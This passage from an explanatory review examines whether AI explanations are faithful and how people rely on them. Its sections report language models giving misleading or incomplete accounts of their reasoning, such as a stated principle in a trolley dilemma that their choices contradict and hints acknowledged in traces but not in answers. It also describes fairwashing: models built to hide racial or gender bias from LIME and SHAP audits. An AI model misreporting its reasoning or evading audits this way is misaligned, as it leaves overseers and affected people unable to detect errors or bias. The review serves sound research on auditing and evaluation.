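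This limits what a high score can prove. NSG measures what a reader can do with an explanation, so it is only indirect evidence about the process that produced the answer. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a language model's explanation of a human choice can help predict the choice and still be a rationalisation of it.

The scores also complicate the advice to read the trace, because for the Qwen 3 models, predictors did better with the short explanations written for users than with the full traces. The traces were more than five times as long, and the predictors may have struggled to find the important parts. The trace is still the better place to look for an undisclosed influence, since in the hint tests, models acknowledged the hints far more often in their traces than in their answers.

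### The explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading. The rate was highest for very small models and mostly between 6% and 9% for the leading proprietary ones. The definition doesn't exclude cases where the predictors would have guessed wrong anyway, so some of these explanations may not have caused the errors.

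In one example, the model's explanation was clearly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the car to continue straight again, because the numbers were still equal and swerving was still an active measure. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle can't have settled the first case, and the sex of the pedestrians evidently mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

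Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts. The rest of the data doesn't support the idea that models mainly hide their use of sensitive traits. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were no more common in pairs that differed in race, sex or age than in other pairs. They were more common when the pair differed in education or occupation. In the breast cancer cases, a difference in radiation therapy raised the risk of a misleading explanation by 83%.

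This conclusion comes from settings in which a model has no obvious reason to misreport, so it leaves open what happens when a model does have one. The test also covers only yes-or-no answers, mostly about cases that fit in a table. A physician's question about a long, untidy conversation is harder to vary in a controlled way.

### Why human readers gained so little

All the predictors in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 people as well as model judges. Participants saw a yes-or-no trivia question, the answer given by a "robot" (actually GPT-4), and a follow-up question. They guessed how the robot would answer the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

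Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct guesses out of 700. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Seeing each question a second time may have made them more confident, but the small gain in accuracy hardly justified the increase. The model judges' accuracy rose far more, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one.

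The participants' notes help explain the difference. People did well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, they had to guess. Some went from a right guess to a wrong one because of a detail that sounded relevant. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and inferred that the robot would call police officers' work dangerous.

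The two studies are compatible. Mayne and colleagues show that the explanations contain usable information, since a language model can extract it, but Hong and Roth's participants extracted very little. This is the previous section's distinction between what an ideal reasoner could gain from a signal and what people actually gain. The studies also used different materials. When two patient records differ in one or two entries, it is fairly clear what to look for in an explanation, but the answer to a reworded trivia question may depend on a fact that the explanation didn't cover.

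Some of the model judges' advantage may also come from the scoring. A judge first decided whether the material allowed any inference about the follow-up, so an explanation could raise the judge's score by making it more likely to guess. Hong and Roth tested too few people on too few questions to show whether explanations helped people slightly or not at all. They also caution that an explanation can help people predict a model without describing it faithfully.

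### How a biased model can look innocent

Calculated attribution scores don't depend on how well a model describes itself, but the calculation has a weakness of its own.

LIME, one of the two attribution methods in the X-ray example, explains a prediction by making many altered copies of the case and asking the model about each one. It then looks for a simple weighted sum of the features, g, that imitates the model, f, on those copies. To do so it minimises

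Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]²

together with a penalty for using many features. Here x′ stands for an altered copy, and π(x′) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weights in g become the attribution scores. SHAP, the other method, fits a similar sum, but it makes its copies by keeping random subsets of the features, and its weights come from game theory.

Many of these copies don't resemble any real person. A copy of a loan application might combine an age of 19 with 30 years in the same job. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or gender on real crime and credit records but followed a harmless, unrelated rule on artificial inputs. LIME and SHAP ranked race or gender first when the same bias was undisguised, but assigned the importance to unrelated features in the disguised models.

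*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, and got nearly identical results. LIME and SHAP made no arithmetical mistake in summarising the model's outputs on their test inputs, but those outputs had little to do with how the model treated real people.

Researchers call this fairwashing. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) credit Aïvodji and colleagues with formalising it in 2019 as building a stand-in model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations. Popoola and Sheppard also describe why an auditor would want explanations. A lender's model could approve two applicants who differ only in ethnicity, yet count the same debt more heavily against one of them. Because both were approved, an auditor could detect the bias only from the model's reasons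 for each decision.

### Detecting a falsified attribution

An auditor who suspects fairwashing needs a way to grade the explanation. One established method compares it with a correct set of scores, but nobody has such a set for real models. Another alters the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. This again requires running the model on artificial inputs, and a disguised model will apply its harmless rule to them.

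*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called AXE that uses only real records. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different means.) AXE takes the few features an explanation ranks highest and finds the real cases most similar on those features. It then tries to predict the model's output for the case being explained from the model's outputs for these similar cases. The more often the prediction is right, the better the explanation scores.

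In a hypothetical example, a lender's model refuses every applicant from one ethnic group and accepts everyone else. A falsified explanation attributes one applicant's refusal to their phone contract. The model accepted three of the five applicants with the most similar contracts, so AXE wrongly predicts an acceptance. An accurate explanation would name ethnicity, and because the model refused all five of the applicants most similar on that feature, AXE would correctly predict the refusal.

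Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected this form of fairwashing with a 100% success rate. The disguise doesn't prevent detection because AXE never uses the model's behavior on artificial inputs.

The result applies to attribution scores for tabular data, and to an attack in which the innocent-looking features have no connection with the sensitive one. In real datasets, they are usually connected. If nearly everyone in the rejected group lives in the same few postcodes, an explanation based on postcode will predict the refusals almost as well as one based on ethnicity. AXE would give both a high score, since it measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model used it. The auditor also needs real records and the model's true outputs for them, and may have to get both from the company under investigation.

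Chauhan and colleagues tried to make explanations harder to fake. The disguise depends on how well the model can tell artificial inputs from real ones. As that ability improves, LIME works at first and then fails abruptly, while SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies the LIME and SHAP scores for each feature, in the hope that one method will work where the other fails.

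Chauhan and colleagues measured how well the model spotted artificial inputs using the F1 score, for which 1 is perfect. SHLIME stayed above 0.8 on their scale of explanation accuracy until F1 reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. LIME alone begins to fail at about the same point, so SHLIME's advantage is mainly that it declines more slowly. The comparison also favours SHLIME because the disguised models were trained to recognise the artificial inputs of LIME or SHAP, but never those of the combination. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they haven't yet established whether SHLIME explains ordinary, undisguised models as well as LIME and SHAP do.

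Popoola and Sheppard doubt that any such repair can be enough. They argue that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model reasons fairly, because observations of a model can't settle the question without causal assumptions. This doesn't contradict the AXE result, since a test can reliably expose one known kind of falsification without certifying that a model that passes is fair.

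### When the provider and the reader want different things

A company can mislead people with attribution scores by choosing among legitimate methods, without building a disguised model. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction that a patient had diabetes. The patient's body mass index counted as evidence against diabetes in SHAP but for it in LIME. A gradient-based method gave the most weight to family history, while a related method emphasized glucose, body mass index and blood pressure.

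For engineers debugging their own model, this disagreement is a nuisance they have every reason to investigate. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose when the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. A refused loan applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, and the lender would rather not supply any. The lender can pick whichever combination of model, explanation method and settings looks most defensible. The applicant sees one set of scores and has no correct set to compare it with.

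Disclosure helps with company accounts, even when interests are opposed, because accountants follow agreed rules and an outsider with access to the books can show that a figure is false. But when four explanation methods each follow a published procedure and disagree about body mass index, the applicant can't show that the lender's choice among them was wrong. A test like AXE could narrow the options by ranking the four sets of scores, provided someone other than the lender runs it.

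### Faithful but wrong, unfaithful but right

Even a perfect faithfulness test wouldn't show whether the diagnosis is right, which is the physician's main question. Young illustrates this with MMLU, one of the two question sets in the hint experiment. Its official answer key contains errors in roughly 6.7% of questions. These errors distort any measure of the models' accuracy but don't affect the faithfulness scores, since checking whether a trace mentions the hint doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

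In the data of Mayne and colleagues, faithfulness and correctness even moved in opposite directions. The models labelled their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. Explanations of high-confidence answers raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for low-confidence ones. But only 57.3% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 67.8% of the low-confidence ones. The models seldom chose "low", and they may have done so on an unusual mix of questions, so this pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it does show that a reader can't infer that an answer is right from a faithful explanation.

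The model might have based its diagnosis of the chest-pain patient on the relief from antacids and given an explanation that accurately reports this. If the pain comes from the heart, the diagnosis is wrong even though the explanation is faithful. The physician can at least see what the diagnosis was based on and question it.

The opposite case is harder to notice. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A reader who checked only the solutions would have had little reason to suspect that the explanations left anything out.

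Suppose the patient does have reflux, although the model based its diagnosis on the fact that a digestive-disease clinic took the booking. The physician who signs the unfaithful note still treats the patient correctly. The next patient from that clinic has angina and describes the pain in much the same words. The model proposes reflux again, with a very similar note, and the physician remembers that the last diagnosis was right.

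## How to tell an explanation that informs from one that only persuades

A hospital that adds explanations to its diagnostic system will probably look first at how often physicians accept the diagnoses. Suppose the system is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, physicians accept 50 of the right diagnoses and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 70 diagnoses instead of 60. If the ten extra diagnoses are all right, the explanations have helped ten patients. If they are all wrong, physicians now accept every mistake the system makes. The acceptance rate is 70% either way, so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

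### Four outcomes and two quantities

To find out, a researcher needs to know which predictions were right and has to count four outcomes separately:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is right | Correct acceptance | Needless rejection |
| Prediction is wrong | Overreliance | Caught error |

Two rates summarise this table: A_right, the share of right predictions that people accept, and A_wrong, the share of wrong predictions that they accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, turns these two rates into two more useful quantities. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who take advice from an AI system:

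d′ = z(A_right) − z(A_wrong)

c = −½ · [z(A_right) + z(A_wrong)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The theory assumes that the reader finds each prediction, together with its explanation, more or less convincing and accepts those that pass some threshold. Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is how much more convincing right predictions seem than wrong ones on average, in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, c, shows where the threshold lies. A negative c means the reader leans towards accepting.

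An explanation that informs readers raises d′, their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. One that only persuades them lowers c, making them more willing to accept any prediction, without changing d′. A reader who accepts 84% of right predictions and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A reader who accepts 84% of both has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why the distinction matters. In this experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the advice. Others also saw a written explanation, the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, or both. The share of correct decisions, which Mishra and colleagues call appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8% with the advice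 alone to 66.9% with both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

People who saw everything made more correct decisions mainly because they accepted more advice, and most of the advice was right. They accepted 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8% among people who saw the bare advice, but also 64.6% of the wrong advice, up from 56.2%. From these rates, d′ is 0.31 with the bare advice and 0.38 with everything, a difference well within sampling error. Acceptance bias moved much further, from −0.31 to −0.56. Anyone who accepted all the advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, better than any of the four groups.

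Mishra and colleagues had also chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the photographs and the technical data led to the same verdict. People who could see that the verdicts agreed still accepted the advice more often, even though agreement didn't make it more likely to be right.

### What the published measures count

Researchers say that a person relies on AI appropriately if they accept its right advice and reject its wrong advice, but they measure this in many ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on which measure to use. These are the main ones:

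| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Correct final decisions | Whether people recognised good advice or just accepted more of it |
| Agreement fraction | Decisions that match the AI's advice | Whether the advice was right |
| Switch fraction | Changes of mind after seeing the advice | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Weight of advice | How far a person moves towards the advice | Whether they moved towards the truth |
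| Overreliance and underreliance | Wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected | What the person would have decided alone |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | How often people who start out wrong switch to right advice | Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | How often people who start out right resist wrong advice | The same cases |

Weight of advice comes from research on how people use one another's estimates. Its usual form is

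weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a buyer values a car at €10,000, the AI suggests €12,000 and the buyer settles on €11,500, the weight on the AI's suggestion is 0.75. It would be 0.75 whether the car was worth €12,000 or €9,000. The weight measures influence, but an explanation that raises it could be informing buyers or misleading them.

RAIR and RSR come closer to measuring discrimination because they measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. When there are only two possible answers, they are the same rates as in signal detection, restricted to cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. In those cases, RAIR is A_right and RSR is 1 − A_wrong.

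RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt good advice than explanations based on features alone (higher RAIR), but less likely to resist bad advice than no explanation (lower RSR). Both results could come from nothing more than a stronger tendency to accept advice, though they look like a benefit and a harm when reported separately. Only d′ would show whether people had also become better at telling good advice from bad.

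RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so they also miss a serious kind of error. A physician who already suspects reflux may stop considering the heart after reading a fluent note in favour of reflux. If the physician and the AI are both wrong, neither measure counts the case.

Leaving out the cases where people and the AI agreed from the start can even change which way people seem to lean. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, and looked only at disagreements. People adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. They leaned strongly towards rejecting the advice, whereas the car buyers leaned towards accepting it. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the excluded cases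 made up about two thirds of the total and would mostly have counted as acceptances.

RAIR and RSR also require the person to give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step procedure, at least in part. The procedure doesn't suit people who need the explanation because they have no idea of the answer.

In a more basic objection, Guo and colleagues argue in their 2024 framework that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, it seems they should have followed its advice more often. Yet in several experiments with this result, the experimenters traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which they called overreliance. The definition also judges each decision by its outcome, even though following advice that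 is 90% likely to be right is a good choice even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

Guo and colleagues tested their framework on an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust it less would have been of little use.

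### An experiment with five kinds of explanation

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment.

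The study had five conditions, with 25 people in each. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by a second model, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer. The table gives the results, with d′ and c calculated from the published acceptance rates. False trust, the study's own main measure, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

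| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

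In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the reasoning trace told right answers from wrong ones at least as well, measured by d′, as people who read the two-sided explanation. Compared with people who saw only the answer, readers of the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. If the trace had persuaded people regardless of correctness, both shares should have risen. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

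The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one with which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with no explanation. But with the summary of the trace, people also accepted 5.6 points more of the right answers and 3.2 points fewer of the wrong ones. The trace itself also meets the description, though people accepted only 0.2 points fewer of the wrong answers with it.

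The one-sided explanation comes closest to fitting the paper's conclusion. People who read it accepted more wrong answers than any other group and had the strongest acceptance bias. But even in this group, acceptance rose much more for right answers than for wrong ones.

The false-trust rate creates another problem for the conclusion. According to the paper, traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust, but people who saw no explanation had a higher rate of false trust, as the study defines it, than people who saw any kind of explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that the people without explanations lacked the knowledge to judge a bare answer, which is plausible, since their d′ was close to zero.

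The false-trust rate also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Half the answers in this study were wrong, so a person who accepted answers at random would have a rate of 50%. If only a tenth had been wrong, and the people who saw no explanation had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their false-trust rate would have been 9%. An AI developer could report this as a great improvement in how people use its product, even though people would be no better at spotting errors.

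The two-sided explanation still has an advantage over the trace. Its readers discriminated between right and wrong answers about as well, with less bias toward accepting, and they accepted the fewest wrong answers of any group. If accepting a right answer gains 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 1, as in the tampering example, the trace and the two-sided explanation tie at about 0.10 points per answer. If accepting a wrong answer loses more than 1 point, the two-sided explanation is better. But once that loss reaches about 1.5 points, people in all five conditions would have done better to reject every answer, because half the answers were wrong and no group discriminated well enough to make up for that.

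### What survives the sampling error

With 25 people and eight problems each, every condition rests on about 200 judgements, 100 of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The standard error of d′, a measure of how much it would vary if the study were repeated with new participants, is approximately

SE(d′) = √( A_right(1 − A_right) / (n · φ_right²) + A_wrong(1 − A_wrong) / (n · φ_wrong²) )

Here n is 100, and φ is the height of the normal curve at the corresponding z-score. For the reasoning trace, the two terms are about 0.019 and 0.016, so the standard error is about 0.19. The other conditions have similar standard errors. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about ±0.36 for each d′ and about ±0.5 for the difference between two of them.

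By this estimate, people in each of the four conditions with an explanation did better than guessing, while people who saw only the answer may have been guessing. It is tempting to infer that explanations helped, but the direct comparisons are too uncertain:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| d′, trace minus answer only | 0.42 | −0.09 to 0.93 |
| d′, two-sided minus answer only | 0.38 | −0.13 to 0.89 |
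| d′, trace minus two-sided | 0.04 | −0.48 to 0.55 |
| Wrong answers accepted, one-sided minus two-sided | 11 points | −3 to 25 points |
| Right answers accepted, trace minus answer only | 15 points | 2 to 28 points |
| Right answers accepted, one-sided minus answer only | 14 points | 1 to 27 points |

Only the last two intervals exclude zero, and only narrowly. They are also the best of many possible comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance alone. The calculation treats all the judgements as independent, but each person made eight, and some people are more inclined to accept answers than others. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements would widen the interval for the trace just enough to include zero.

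So the study can't show that the two-sided explanation beats the trace, or that the trace beats no explanation. A study with about 80 people per condition would have a good chance of detecting a gap in d′ as large as the one between the trace and no explanation. If the trace and the two-sided explanation really differ by only 0.04, detecting that difference would take thousands of people per condition.

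Persuasive explanations also make this kind of measurement harder. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) compares two sets of results from 28 trials, each with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. When the observer says "yes" in half the trials, its standard error is 0.50, and when the observer says "yes" in 22 of them, it rises to 0.61. If an explanation convinces nearly everyone, researchers have few rejections to learn from and need more participants to find out whether it informed anybody.

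The formula for d′ assumes that right and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they seem. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* reports that this assumption is often violated. Schwarz describes an alternative that doesn't need it, the odds ratio, which divides the odds of accepting a right answer by the odds of accepting a wrong one. For the trace, these odds are 75 to 25 and 54 to 46, which gives a ratio of 2.6. The two-sided explanation scores 2.4, the one-sided explanation 2.1, the summary 1.9 and the bare answer 1.3. This is the same order as with d′, so the trace ranks first under both formulas.

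### Why trust ratings are a weak substitute

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than finding out which of its answers were right. Fan and colleagues' trust miscalibration gap, for example, is based on such ratings. But a rating of the whole system can't show whether people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Two physicians may both give a diagnostic system 6 out of 7, although one signs every note and the other catches most of the errors.

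A rating isn't a reliable guide to how often people follow the advice, either. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. Some of the rest is surely noise, but a researcher with only the ratings would know little about how often any one participant followed the advice.

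Ratings are more useful if researchers collect them for each case and compare the ratings for right answers with those for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues asked participants after every problem whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. A company that chose its explanations by this rating would pick the one-sided kind, whose readers accepted the most wrong answers.

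The published percentages imply that people accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers whose traces they called helpful, but only 11 of the 49 whose traces they called unhelpful. It isn't clear whether the judgment of helpfulness came first, since people may call a trace helpful because they have already decided to believe the answer. There was no such pattern with the two-sided explanations. People accepted 30 of the 66 wrong answers whose explanations they called helpful, and 15 of the 30 whose explanations they called unhelpful.

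## How people use explanations when nobody is trying to mislead them

On average, explanations made no detectable difference to the results in 106 experiments where people made decisions with an AI system's help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled these experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of the experiments had several conditions, so together they yielded 370 effect sizes. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together.

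Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison, and they suggest that researchers focus on other factors.

The results did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One team used the same design for three tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On another, classifying photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro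 and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

The null result does not rule out an effect of explanations, because the experiments that included them may have differed from the others in tasks, participants and AI systems, and any of these differences could hide an effect. Results varied greatly between experiments, so explanations may help in some tasks and do harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues had too few experiments to look for such patterns. Most of the experiments are also too old to have tested explanations written by current language models.

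*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites experiments with mixed results. In several, people decided more accurately with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone or with no help. In another, on predicting incomes, examples of similar cases helped people when the AI was right, while feature-based explanations seemed to increase overreliance when it was wrong.

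### More persuasion without more accuracy

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written by a language model on 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether people in a census had earned more than a certain amount, and half judged whether secondary-school students had passed a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about each case and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about seven times in ten. A quarter saw nothing more. The others also read an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prediction for each case was the same in every style, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

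Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. The groups did differ in how often they followed the prediction (p = 0.03). Only the neutral explanation clearly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Participants also took longer to decide after reading them.

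People followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate, which is odd. Suppose the AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and people follow it in ten more cases than before. If those ten are a typical mix, the AI is right in seven and wrong in three, so people make a net four more correct decisions. Accuracy would stay level only if the AI were wrong in five of the ten.

The data show some signs of this. Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. They hadn't planned this analysis, and an experiment of this size could easily have missed a gain in accuracy of two or three points. The extra reliance may therefore have improved accuracy slightly, but it is very unlikely to have improved it much.

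### A task where explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a very different result with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty science and engineering students each answered ten difficult questions and earned money for every correct answer. They all saw an answer from ChatGPT-5. The researchers had picked questions so that six of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. There were 20 students in each of four groups:

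| What students saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| AI answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with the answer alone. About 16 points came from accepting more of the right answers, and the other 8 from correcting more of the wrong ones, which meant rejecting the AI's answer and choosing the right one. A stronger tendency to accept answers could explain the first gain but not the second. Only the group that saw these explanations scored above 60%, the score a student would get by accepting every answer. Even so, that group left more than half of the AI's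 errors uncorrected.

The size of the second gain is uncertain because it is based on only four questions. The paper also gives identical test statistics for corrections and for overall accuracy, which is probably a copying error. A rough calculation from the percentages puts the 95% interval for the 20-point rise in corrections at about 5 to 35 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

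Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Students scored 24.6% on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI's answer. It made no significant difference whether the answer came with a written explanation, a heat map of the important regions, a set of probabilities or nothing. Students with the written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although this difference could be due to chance.

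In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation didn't raise it further (48.8%). Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer and rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Hong and Roth's participants, who were trying to predict a model's answers, also gained far more confidence than accuracy from explanations.

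### The cost of checking

The leading account of these mixed results concerns how much work it takes to check an answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They consider faithfulness much less important for a single decision, since even a faithful explanation may not show whether the answer is correct.

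Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. An AI system reports that there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system draws the route, the person can trace it in a few seconds. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions can be very hard to find but are easy to check. The person can use the drawing to confirm the system's answer but not to refute it, because a drawn route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no other route.

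When checking is easy, even a poor AI can be useful. Suppose a person recognises every right answer, accepts it, and solves the remaining problems alone. If the AI is right in a share a of cases and the person alone in a share h, then

accuracy together = a + (1 − a) · h

With an AI that is right only 10% of the time, someone who scores 80% alone would reach 82%, and someone who scores 50% would reach 55%. This assumes the AI's correct answers aren't mainly to problems the person would have solved anyway.

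Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people also outperformed both when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so it isn't clear that the explanations contributed anything.

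One of the five successes was a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which the explanation highlighted a path. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so those who accept a wrong answer after ignoring its explanation may have judged that reading it would take too much effort. On this view, an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy enough, even if it doesn't completely settle whether the answer is right.

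The pattern across the 29 results is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew each experiment's outcome when they decided which explanations allowed checking, so the two newer experiments are a better test.

The account fits the result of Marusich and colleagues well. An explanation can show that a married manager with a university degree probably earned more than the threshold. But some people who match that description earned less, and nothing in the table of facts identifies them. Even participants who read the explanation carefully couldn't use it to find out what the person had earned.

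The LSAT result is harder to fit. Fok and Weld classified the explanations in an earlier LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues as not allowing people to check the answer, and they listed its result as one of three ambiguous ones. Yet Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit on the same type of question.

The content of the explanations may account for the difference. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four possible answers and how it related to the argument. A student could compare these notes and notice that the case for the AI's choice was weak. In the visual puzzles, where explanations didn't help, the model was told to explain only the best choice. Fok and Weld had predicted a similar difference for a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They expected that showing people only a route to the AI's recommended exit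 would help little, but that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would let them check the answer.

This explanation is plausible but has not been tested fairly, since the LSAT questions and the visual puzzles also differed in other ways. Their explanations came from different models, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal arguments better than shapes. The experts' explanations, taken from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, also existed for every answer choice but helped much less. If the students saw all of them, covering every option can't be the whole reason for ChatGPT-5's advantage.

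Researchers could settle this by giving one group notes on all four answers and another group only the note on the AI's answer, with the same model and questions. Without such a test, they can too easily label an explanation checkable after learning that it helped.

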